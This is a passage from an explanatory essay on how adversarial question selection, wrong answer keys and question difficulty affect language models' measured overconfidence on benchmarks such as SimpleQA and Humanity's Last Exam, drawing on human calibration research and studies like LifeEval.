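Wei and colleagues worried that they had made SimpleQA hard for GPT-4o but easy for other models, so they also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models. All four scored below GPT-4o, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was about nine points behind. They concluded that SimpleQA was probably hard for leading models in general.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the check doesn't show how much selection lowered the scores of either company's models. Without scores on the rejected questions, a low Claude score could mean that Claude shared GPT-4o's errors, or that the questions were obscure enough to be hard however they were selected. Claude's frequent refusals also make the comparison harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4o on attempted questions, so selection may have imposed some penalty specific to GPT-4o.

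In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA and two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, using the same procedure. FaVIQ derives from questions people had asked because they wanted to know the answer. The models gave an answer and a stated confidence, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | SimpleQA | FaVIQ | TriviaQA |
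|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35%, 0.45 | 56%, 0.32 | 90%, 0.07 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20%, 0.61 | 55%, 0.36 | 90%, 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8%, 0.75 | 47%, 0.43 | 81%, 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 13%, 0.76 | 45%, 0.46 | 83%, 0.07 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7%, 0.63 | 39%, 0.50 | 78%, 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6%, 0.80 | 36%, 0.53 | 75%, 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5%, 0.81 | 31%, 0.59 | 67%, 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5%, 0.80 | 36%, 0.58 | 70%, 0.23 |
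| QwQ-32B | 8%, 0.68 | 38%, 0.53 | 75%, 0.16 |

Every model's accuracy and calibration were worst on SimpleQA and best on TriviaQA. The average ECE was 0.70 on SimpleQA, 0.48 on FaVIQ and 0.13 on TriviaQA. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or 97% on TriviaQA and 80% on SimpleQA. By this estimate, its confidence was about 17 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, while its accuracy was about 55 points lower. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o also declined some questions.

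We can't attribute all of SimpleQA's higher calibration error to adversarial collection. Nobody picked the FaVIQ or TriviaQA questions by testing them on GPT-4, yet the average ECE differs by 0.35 between those two sets, more than the 0.22 between FaVIQ and SimpleQA. The three sets also contain different kinds of questions. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and a model that gets the year right can still get the day wrong. TriviaQA has been public since 2017, so the models' training data may include some of its answers. Chhikara also used only the first 1,000 questions from one part of TriviaQA, and only the half of a FaVIQ test set whose proposed answers were correct.

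The models that probably helped to choose SimpleQA's questions show no obvious extra penalty. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.38 higher on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, the smallest rise among the nine models. The largest was 0.69, for Llama-3-70B. But GPT-4o may have learned more obscure facts, which would hide a penalty. GPT-4-turbo is a better comparison because it was within two points of GPT-4o on both ordinary sets, yet it was 15 points behind on SimpleQA. Its errors may have had more influence on the selection, or GPT-4o may have learned more of the kind of fact that SimpleQA tests. These explanations can't be separated without a list of the GPT-4 versions that the question writers used.

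Chhikara also turned all three sets into multiple-choice tests, using GPT-4o-mini to write three wrong options for each question. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose to 96% and its ECE rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08. GPT-4o was therefore better calibrated on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, and about as well calibrated as on FaVIQ, where its ECE was also 0.04. SimpleQA's writers had selected questions that produced errors in free answers, and many of those errors disappear when the model can see the right answer and easily rule out the wrong ones. The smaller models also improved but stayed overconfident, with an ECE of 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini.

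## Wrong answer keys among the questions that survive

Some of a model's apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. According to the key, the damage was in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the answer to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A model that answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong, and the benchmark accepted only questions that models failed.

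Anyone who searches for questions that models get wrong will also collect questions with wrong answer keys. When a question writer's answer is mistaken, the writer sees every model give a different answer, which looks the same as every model being wrong.

### How the filter concentrates faulty questions

Let $w$ be the share of the question pool with a wrong key and $a$ the model's accuracy on the rest. If the model's answer never happens to match a wrong key, every faulty question looks like a model error, and

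$$\text{faulty share of apparent errors} = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-a)}$$

If 3% of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, a model that is right on 90% of the others appears to fail all 30 faulty questions and really does fail 97 of the 970 sound ones. Faulty questions then make up 24% of its apparent errors. If the model is right on 98% of the sound questions, it fails about 19 of them, and the faulty share rises to 61%. The share rises because filtering against a stronger target model removes more sound questions but no more faulty ones.

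Using a larger panel of models also raises the share of surviving questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose the 970 sound questions are half easy and half hard, each model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance for a hard one, and the models' errors are otherwise unrelated. About 6% of the questions that one model fails then have wrong keys, compared with about 10% of those that six models all fail.

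If the question writer shares a misconception with the models, however, the models' answers match the wrong key and the filter discards the question. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the build-up of faulty questions. But filters also tend to keep questions that are merely disputed, according to the analysis of annotator disagreement in the experiments that used 18 models as filters.

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of logged attempts got past the models. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key and all of those got through, they would make up about 16% of what reached the human reviewers. This is only an illustration, since attempts aren't separate questions and reviewers later rejected most of the submissions. But the reviewers were a weak safeguard against wrong keys, because Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than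 five minutes. SimpleQA's second, independent answer to each question was a better check for wrong keys.

### Justified confidence that counts as overconfidence

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and is right on 950 of them. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, about 922 answers count as right, and this perfectly calibrated model looks about three points overconfident. Suppose a test maker then keeps all the apparent errors but only a random tenth of the answers that counted as right.

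| | Measured with the faulty key | Measured with a correct key |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on test | 171 | 171 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 71% |
| Mean confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Overconfidence gap | 41 points | 24 points |

Selection on real errors accounts for 24 points of the gap, and wrong answer keys account for the other 17. The same keys added only three points before selection. They also lower AUROC, because confident right answers are scored as wrong.

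Asking the model again doesn't correct for a wrong answer key. A chance error often disappears on the second attempt, but a model that gave the right answer will usually repeat it and be marked wrong again. A wrong key therefore has the same effect as a persistent error made with high confidence.

The model also cannot anticipate a wrong answer key, because it never sees the key. A badly written question is part of the model's input, however, and models were somewhat less confident when the question was flawed. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, models' average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points.

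### How many keys are wrong

The highest estimate for Humanity's Last Exam comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature. FutureHouse noticed errors while testing its agents on the text-only chemistry and biology questions, then checked the benchmark's answers to them using AI analysis and human experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of these answers incorrect or misleading, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 points.

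FutureHouse counted an answer as faulty if peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with it. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the expected answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only five atoms of this element, it is probably a solid, and published inventories of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. That answer is hard to defend. But a conflicting paper doesn't always prove an answer wrong, so 29% is better read as the share of answers open to serious challenge.

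Phan and colleagues responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how much dissent each review required to flag a question. They report a 15.4% disagreement rate for the whole public set.

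They defend these rates as normal for difficult, expert-written benchmarks, and note that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a reasonable defence of the question writers, but a disputed key affects calibration differently from a wrong one. If experts are split, a model shouldn't be 95% confident in either answer, so losing the mark is fair evidence that it was overconfident, and its confidence is excusable only if the key is clearly wrong.

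Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found clearer errors in physics questions they reviewed for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether AI models can check each other's reasoning. They took the text-only, exact-match physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and dropped those that needed only recall. Of the 99 that remained, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, and the team reported these to the organisers. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 10% to 25%, and the rate may differ for multiple-choice or recall questions.

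Yeadon and colleagues also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One was about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, and solving it required assuming a maximum number of cycles. The answer key was based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

Estimated error rates are lower for the other two benchmarks. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer a random sample of 1,000 questions, and this trainer disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. They traced about half of the disagreements to real problems with the question, such as ambiguity or conflicting websites, and so put the error rate at about 3%. For TruthfulQA, two outsiders disagreed with the reference answers on 6% and 7% of the questions they checked, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes.

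A 3% benchmark error rate matters more when the model is more accurate. GPT-4o answered about 61% of SimpleQA incorrectly, so faulty questions can explain only about one in twenty of its errors. For a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, they would explain more than a third.

### What correction did to scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 public questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several AI models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision, and 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams separately proposed repairs to the faulty questions, AI models proposed more, and internal experts chose the final versions, which gave 1,143 revised questions. The reviewers could not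 settle whether the remaining 689 were valid, so they labeled them "uncertain".

Probably more than 668 questions had correct keys, since many revisions changed only the explanation, which is not scored, and "uncertain" does not mean wrong. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers marked most of the questions that failed the first stage as uncertain. They reached a verdict more often in mathematics and in biology and medicine, where they found 37% and 38%, respectively, of the answers to such questions invalid.

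Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and listed detailed results for seven. They averaged accuracy over five attempts and measured RMS calibration error with the official code for Humanity's Last Exam. "Revised questions" here means those whose text or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
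|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
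| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |

Over all questions, calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, or between an eighth and a fifth of its original size. Accuracy rose by similar amounts while average confidence hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from more answers counting as right. The faults that Zhai and colleagues corrected explain part of the measured overconfidence, but most of it remains after the corrections, with calibration errors of 32 to 63 points. The 689 uncertain questions may contain more faults.

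The gains over all questions are about a quarter of the gains on the revised ones, which implies that revisions changed the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only items. That is more than the 15.4% disagreement rate from Phan and colleagues, but the figures measure different things, because a repair to faulty notation counts as a change even if the original answer was right.

The models also did better on the repaired questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the repaired questions right, compared with about 40% of the others. One possible explanation is that sound questions passed the filter because they were hard, while many faulty ones passed because their answer keys were wrong. Many of the faulty questions would then be of ordinary difficulty once repaired.

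The other explanation is that the repairs favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence, and they showed earlier model responses to the models that proposed repairs. A question that several strong models all failed could get another expert review. A wrong key that matched the models' answers would attract less attention, so the corrections were more likely to raise scores than to lower them. Experts made all the final decisions, which limits this bias, but nobody has repeated the repairs with experts who couldn't see the models' answers.

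### SimpleQA Verified and HLE-Diamond

SimpleQA Verified removed far more questions for repetition and balance than for wrong answer keys. Haas and colleagues started with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and cut them as follows.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 |
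| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove easier questions | 1,000 |

The original set was very repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The balancing step was meant to keep any one weakness, such as poor recall of dates, from affecting a model's score too much.

This step removed 145 questions because of conflicting sources or ambiguity, 12% of those that reached it. The figure is well above OpenAI's 3%, partly because the two checks used different standards. For example, Haas and colleagues removed a numeric question if any source differed from the key by more than 5%. They had also already selected for difficulty. When several questions shared a source page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and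 they favoured hard questions again when removing duplicates and balancing topics. These choices would all have favoured questions with wrong keys.

The corrections made the test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 56.5% when the disputed questions were removed. It then rose to 58.4% when Haas and colleagues gave numeric answers an acceptable range. The second rise was measured on the same 1,073 questions, so it came entirely from more lenient marking. For example, the key for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738 degrees, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as right.

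Haas and colleagues then made the test harder again, to leave room for future models to improve, by discarding 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini's score to 55.6%. SimpleQA Verified therefore has more accurate answer keys than SimpleQA, but its questions are selected more heavily for model errors, and a calibration score on it reflects both changes.

Artificial Analysis (2026) describes HLE-Diamond, the newer edition of Humanity's Last Exam, as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. According to its methodology page, all the questions require open answers, which a language model compares with the key. It is unclear how the questions were chosen, whether model errors again influenced the choice, or how the keys were checked. If a model scores higher on HLE-Diamond than on the original, the cause could be corrected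 keys, an easier mix of questions, or both.

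## Hard questions without selection on errors: people and models

Repairing the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam removed only an eighth to a fifth of the models' calibration error. The rest may come from how the organisers selected the questions or from how hard the questions are. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure confidence on hard questions that weren't selected for producing errors. Psychologists argued about the same problem in people in the 1990s, and some of their experiments separate difficulty from selection more cleanly than most work on language models does.

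### Overconfidence in people

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a two-choice question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and then states a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found a pattern now called the hard-easy effect, in which people were overconfident on question sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

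Many psychologists took overconfidence as a sign of flawed thinking. According to Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, the proposed flaws included searching memory for evidence that supports an answer already chosen, and wanting to think well of oneself. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) describes an explanation he developed with Dale Griffin, that people respond too much to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the warmth of the praise is the strength and the credibility of the writer is the weight. In their account, people become overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is moderate but extensive.

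In one of their studies, people predicted how someone they had met briefly would act in a series of games that reward both cooperation and betrayal. They were clearly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about their own future choices, about which they had far more evidence. If this account is right, overconfidence is a real error of judgement and should appear on hard questions however a researcher chooses them.

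### The argument that test makers cause it

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, put the blame on the questions. Their theory describes how someone might decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. The person tries to recall the answer. If memory supplies the two populations, or ranges that don't overlap, the person answers with 100% confidence.
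2. If that fails, the person thinks of a wider group to which both cities belong, such as all large German cities. This is the reference class.
3. The person looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with a large population, starting with the most reliable one. One cue is whether a city has a team in the top German football league.
4. The person chooses the city that the first usable cue favours. The stated confidence is the share of cases in the reference class in which that cue gives the right answer. If no cue applies, the person guesses and says 50%.

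In pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one city had a football team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who had learned this from experience would state about 91% confidence and be right about 91% of the time, as long as the questions were a fair sample of city pairs.

General-knowledge tests are seldom fair samples, because their writers like surprising facts. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, but almost everyone gets it wrong. This question is likely to appear in a quiz, unlike a comparison of Berlin and Rome. A test with many such surprising questions lowers people's accuracy but not their confidence, because the cues they rely on seem as trustworthy as ever.

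To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and used all 300 possible pairs as questions. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered these along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They then repeated the experiment with 97 other students and a new random sample of 21 cities.

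| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points |

The same students were therefore well calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on the other. In the first experiment, answers they gave with 100% confidence were right 90.8% of the time on the city pairs and 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no difference to their confidence, and a prize for the best performance didn't reduce it either.

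Students also estimated how many questions in each block of 50 they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, their average estimate was only about one question too low, even though their confidence in single answers was far too high. On the city pairs, they underestimated their score by about nine questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people judge a whole test by their experience of earlier tests, which contained tricky questions, but judge a single answer by their knowledge of cities, without allowing for tricky questions.

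Peter Juslin of Uppsala University independently developed a similar theory. In a 1994 paper, he attributed overconfidence to "informal experimenter-guided selection of almanac items". He too found that people were barely overconfident on randomly drawn questions.

### The reply that random questions are merely easier

The random city pairs were also much easier than the general-knowledge questions, with 72% correct against 53%. Griffin and Tversky (1992) pointed out that the hard-easy effect alone could explain the result. To show that random sampling doesn't eliminate overconfidence, they drew pairs of American states at random and asked which was higher on some attribute. On population, people were 75% confident and 68% accurate. On voting rates and education levels, accuracy was about 50%, and overconfidence was greater.

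Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, strengthened this reply with data from about 25 sets of randomly sampled questions that Juslin and two colleagues had summarised. Across all the sets, average confidence was close to average accuracy. But people were overconfident on all five sets where they got 65% or less right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident on all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty was the main but not the only cause of overconfidence, and said they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced it any further.

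They also doubted that anyone could say which population of questions a general-knowledge test should represent. Predictions of real events avoid this problem because nobody chooses the cases for being misleading. Earlier studies had found overconfidence in these predictions too, such as doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of their random city pairs to match the 50 general-knowledge questions in difficulty, question by question. Students were about as overconfident on this subset as on the general-knowledge questions. The researchers saw this as proof that selection causes overconfidence whatever the topic, but Griffin and Tversky would have predicted the same result because the two sets were equally hard. The check is still a close human counterpart to adversarial collection, because the students were well calibrated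 on the full set of city pairs but not on a subset rich in pairs that many of them had missed.

Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, describes a better way to separate the two explanations, which he used in experiments around 1990. He wanted two sets of questions that were sampled the same way but differed in difficulty. For one experiment, he paired people from a list of 286 famous names and asked 100 students either who was born earlier or who lived longer. The second question is much harder. Most people know that Plato was born before Einstein, but few know which of them lived longer.

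| Question | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was born earlier? | 76.8% | 73.5% | +3.3 points |
| Who lived longer? | 62.3% | 57.1% | +5.2 points |

The students' accuracy fell by 16 points from the easier question to the harder one. They could tell from the question itself that it was hard, and their confidence fell by almost as much. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by only 2 points, so difficulty alone did little harm to calibration here.

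In an earlier study, Hoffrage expected German students to do much worse on pairs of American cities than on pairs of German ones, but they got 76% right on both. They were overconfident by 3.8 points about the German cities and underconfident by 3.7 points about the American ones. Two question sets can therefore be equally hard and sampled in the same way but still give different calibration results, because people feel surer of a subject they know more about.

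### Three statistical effects that resemble the hard-easy effect

Juslin and colleagues argued that researchers had accepted the hard-easy effect too uncritically. Three features of the measurements can produce it even in people with no bias towards overconfidence.

Scale-end effects arise because the confidence scale has limits, which are 50% and 100% when a question has two possible answers. Suppose someone knows exactly how likely each answer is to be right but reports a figure that is 20 points too high or 20 points too low, equally often. If that figure would fall outside the scale, the person reports the nearest end of the scale instead.

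| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% or 75% | 62.5% | +7.5 points |
| 75% | 55% or 95% | 75% | 0 points |
| 95% | 75% or 100% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |

This person looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the change at 75%, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found it. Language models usually state confidence on a scale from 0% to 100%, so for them the change would come at 50%. On questions with a 5% chance of a right answer, the same careless reporting would give 0% or 25%, again averaging 7.5 points too high.

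The next effect, linear dependency, arises because the overconfidence gap is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose four groups of people would each get 75% right on a very long test, and each states 75% confidence. On a short test, two of the groups happen to score 80% and the other two 70%. The low scorers then look overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5 points. A graph of the gap against accuracy shows a perfect hard-easy effect, though every group is perfectly calibrated. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to measure how hard a set is and the other half to measure the gap.

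Regression effects occur because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. If a researcher sorts topics by accuracy, confidence on the hardest topics will usually be closer to the average than accuracy is. Some of this difference comes from measuring both with too few questions or people, and that part shrinks as the data grow. The rest persists with more data, because people reliably do worse on some topics without becoming correspondingly less confident.

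Juslin and colleagues accept that this permanent part is a more genuine hard-easy effect, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people think. If people were overconfident because they searched their memories only for supporting evidence, they would have to do the opposite on easy questions to become underconfident. This is a fair objection to a theory of how people think, but the permanent part is a problem for anyone who relies on the stated confidence, whatever the cause, because answers to hard questions will be wrong more often than that confidence implies.

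### What the review found

Juslin and colleagues then collected the results of studies that used two-answer general-knowledge questions. They called a set of questions representative only if it was a random sample from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world, and classified every other set as selected.

| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data sets | 95 | 35 |
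| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence gap | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | 10 points | 3 points |

Confidence was the same for both kinds of question, and nearly all the difference in the gap came from accuracy. The selected group probably includes some fair samples whose authors didn't describe their method, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

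These averages don't settle Griffin and Tversky's argument, because the representative sets were easier. So Juslin and colleagues looked only at sets where people got less than 70% right, and matched selected and representative sets on accuracy. People averaged 65% correct on both kinds of set. They were overconfident by 10 points on the 29 selected sets and by 5 points on the 12 representative sets, whose questions researchers had drawn at random. The margin of error was 2 points for each figure.

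Brenner and colleagues had said they knew of no such evidence. It also partly supports them, since people were still overconfident on hard questions that nobody had selected. However, the comparison is between studies that differed in participants and topics as well as sampling.

Some of those last 5 points may come from the statistical effects. Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory for scale-end effects and linear dependency. Before correction, a 10-point fall in accuracy went with a 6.3-point rise in overconfidence. Either correction alone reduced the rise to about 4 points, and both together reduced it to 2 points, which was no longer statistically significant. With both corrections, the predicted gap on questions where people do no better than chance was only 3 points. However, the margin of error allows a rise of nearly 5 points for every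 10-point fall in accuracy, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can add up when both corrections are applied. They didn't correct for the permanent kind of regression.

### Language models on ordinary hard questions

The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, all released in 2024 or 2025, show a strong hard-easy effect. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the gap varied widely between question sets. Ten of the eleven were underconfident on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and ten were underconfident on science trivia. OpenAI's o3 got 97.7% of the SAT questions right with a mean confidence of 75.6%.

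The logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test gave the opposite result for the models that did poorly on them. Seven models got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four got more than 95% right. Three of these were within 5 points of perfect average calibration, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points. Examiners wrote the puzzles for law school applicants, so no language model had any part in choosing them.

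Question sets like these differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the person's age at death. The model also states how confident it is that its guess is within a given margin of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). For example, a question may be about an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a margin of 5 years. A smaller margin makes the same question harder.

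LifeEval doesn't mark single answers right or wrong. It uses the life tables of the US Social Security Administration to calculate the probability that a guess falls within the margin. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, this is

$$P(\text{within } r \text{ years}) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, given sex and present age, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The highest probability that any guess could achieve shows how easy the question is. Averaged over the whole test, it is 56.8%.

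Difficulty on LifeEval thus comes from how unpredictable human lifespans are, and Michael and colleagues set the difficulty levels without looking at which questions models failed. At the hardest level, with a margin of one year, models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. At the easiest level, with a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two levels, while the probability of being right rose by 82.

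The statistical effects explain little of this. Linear dependency is largely absent, because LifeEval calculates accuracy from life tables instead of estimating it from a few right and wrong answers. Scale-end effects are possible, since 9.6% is near the bottom of the scale and most errors there push confidence upwards. But the careless reporting in the earlier example, with errors of 20 points either way, would produce a gap of about 5 points, while models showed a gap of 25. Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to regression, because confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

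Models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to question difficulty. The last column of this table shows how much the overconfidence gap grows as questions get harder. A value of 0 means the gap doesn't change with difficulty, and 1 means the model's confidence doesn't fall at all.

| Model | Average probability of being right | Mean confidence | ECE | Growth of the gap with difficulty |
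|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.27 | 1.00 |

These seven models were almost equally accurate on the same questions, so neither difficulty nor selection can explain why their calibration differed. Claude 3 Haiku had about the same confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or within 20, even though the margin was part of the question. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its confidence for narrower margins by almost exactly the right amount.

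The four models at the top of the table are reasoning models. The five reasoning models tested had an ECE of 0.04 as a group, against 0.15 for the six ordinary chat models. But some of them may have done well by remembering the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for this, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was also well calibrated. On the 692 questions where Claude showed no sign of using the tables, its ECE was still 0.04, so a model can adjust its confidence to difficulty without having memorised the answers.

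### Larger models on standard and hard tasks

More recent models still had trouble with hard questions. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 38 tasks in eight areas such as coding, science and understanding people. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from 2023, and the hard tasks came from benchmarks meant to challenge the strongest models. After answering each question, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated six other things, including how much effort the task took and how able it was to do it.

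Larger models had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on the standard tasks, but the gap remained large on the hard tasks even for the largest models. The improvement on standard tasks may not mean that larger models estimate their chance of being correct any better, because high accuracy leaves little room for overconfidence. The hard tasks are a better test, but they include mathematics and science questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so part of the gap may come from selection on errors.

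The effort ratings are more informative, because they came from the same models on the same questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reversed the ratings, so that low effort predicted success, and compared them with accuracy. The reversed ratings were closer to accuracy than confidence was, on both standard and hard tasks. They were also usually better than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Uniformly less optimistic ratings could explain the closer match on hard tasks, but not the better separation. The effort ratings therefore contained information about difficulty that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

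Some models could use this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 32.2%. This rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence and to 39.4% when it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% when it had to answer everything to 53.0% after considering effort, because it almost never declined the questions it would get wrong.

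### How much difficulty can explain

A gap as large as those on adversarially collected benchmarks can arise without selection on errors. GPT-4o was about as accurate on the law school puzzles as in Chhikara's test on SimpleQA, and about as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.50 on the puzzles and 0.45 on SimpleQA. The comparison is rough, because the puzzles were few and multiple-choice while SimpleQA questions are open-ended, but much of GPT-4o's overconfidence on SimpleQA would probably appear on any set of questions equally hard for it. In people, the matched comparison by Juslin and colleagues attributes about half of the overconfidence on hard selected questions to difficulty and the statistical effects that accompany it.

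Difficulty excuses a model's overconfidence only if the model could not have recognised that the question was hard. LifeEval questions include the margin, and models with the same accuracy as Claude 3 Haiku lowered their confidence when the margin was small. If a model's confidence barely falls when questions are visibly harder, that is therefore a fault in the model, and it will lead to a poor calibration score on any hard test, whether or not the test maker filtered the questions.

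To measure the effect of selection separately from that of difficulty, researchers need a comparison set that is just as hard but unfiltered. They have to make its questions harder by a rule fixed in advance, such as a narrower margin or a random draw from more obscure topics, and then compare the model's overconfidence on the two sets at the same accuracy. Searching a question pool for items the model gets wrong would select on errors again, as the subset of hard city pairs showed.

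## Reading the calibration scores on Humanity's Last Exam

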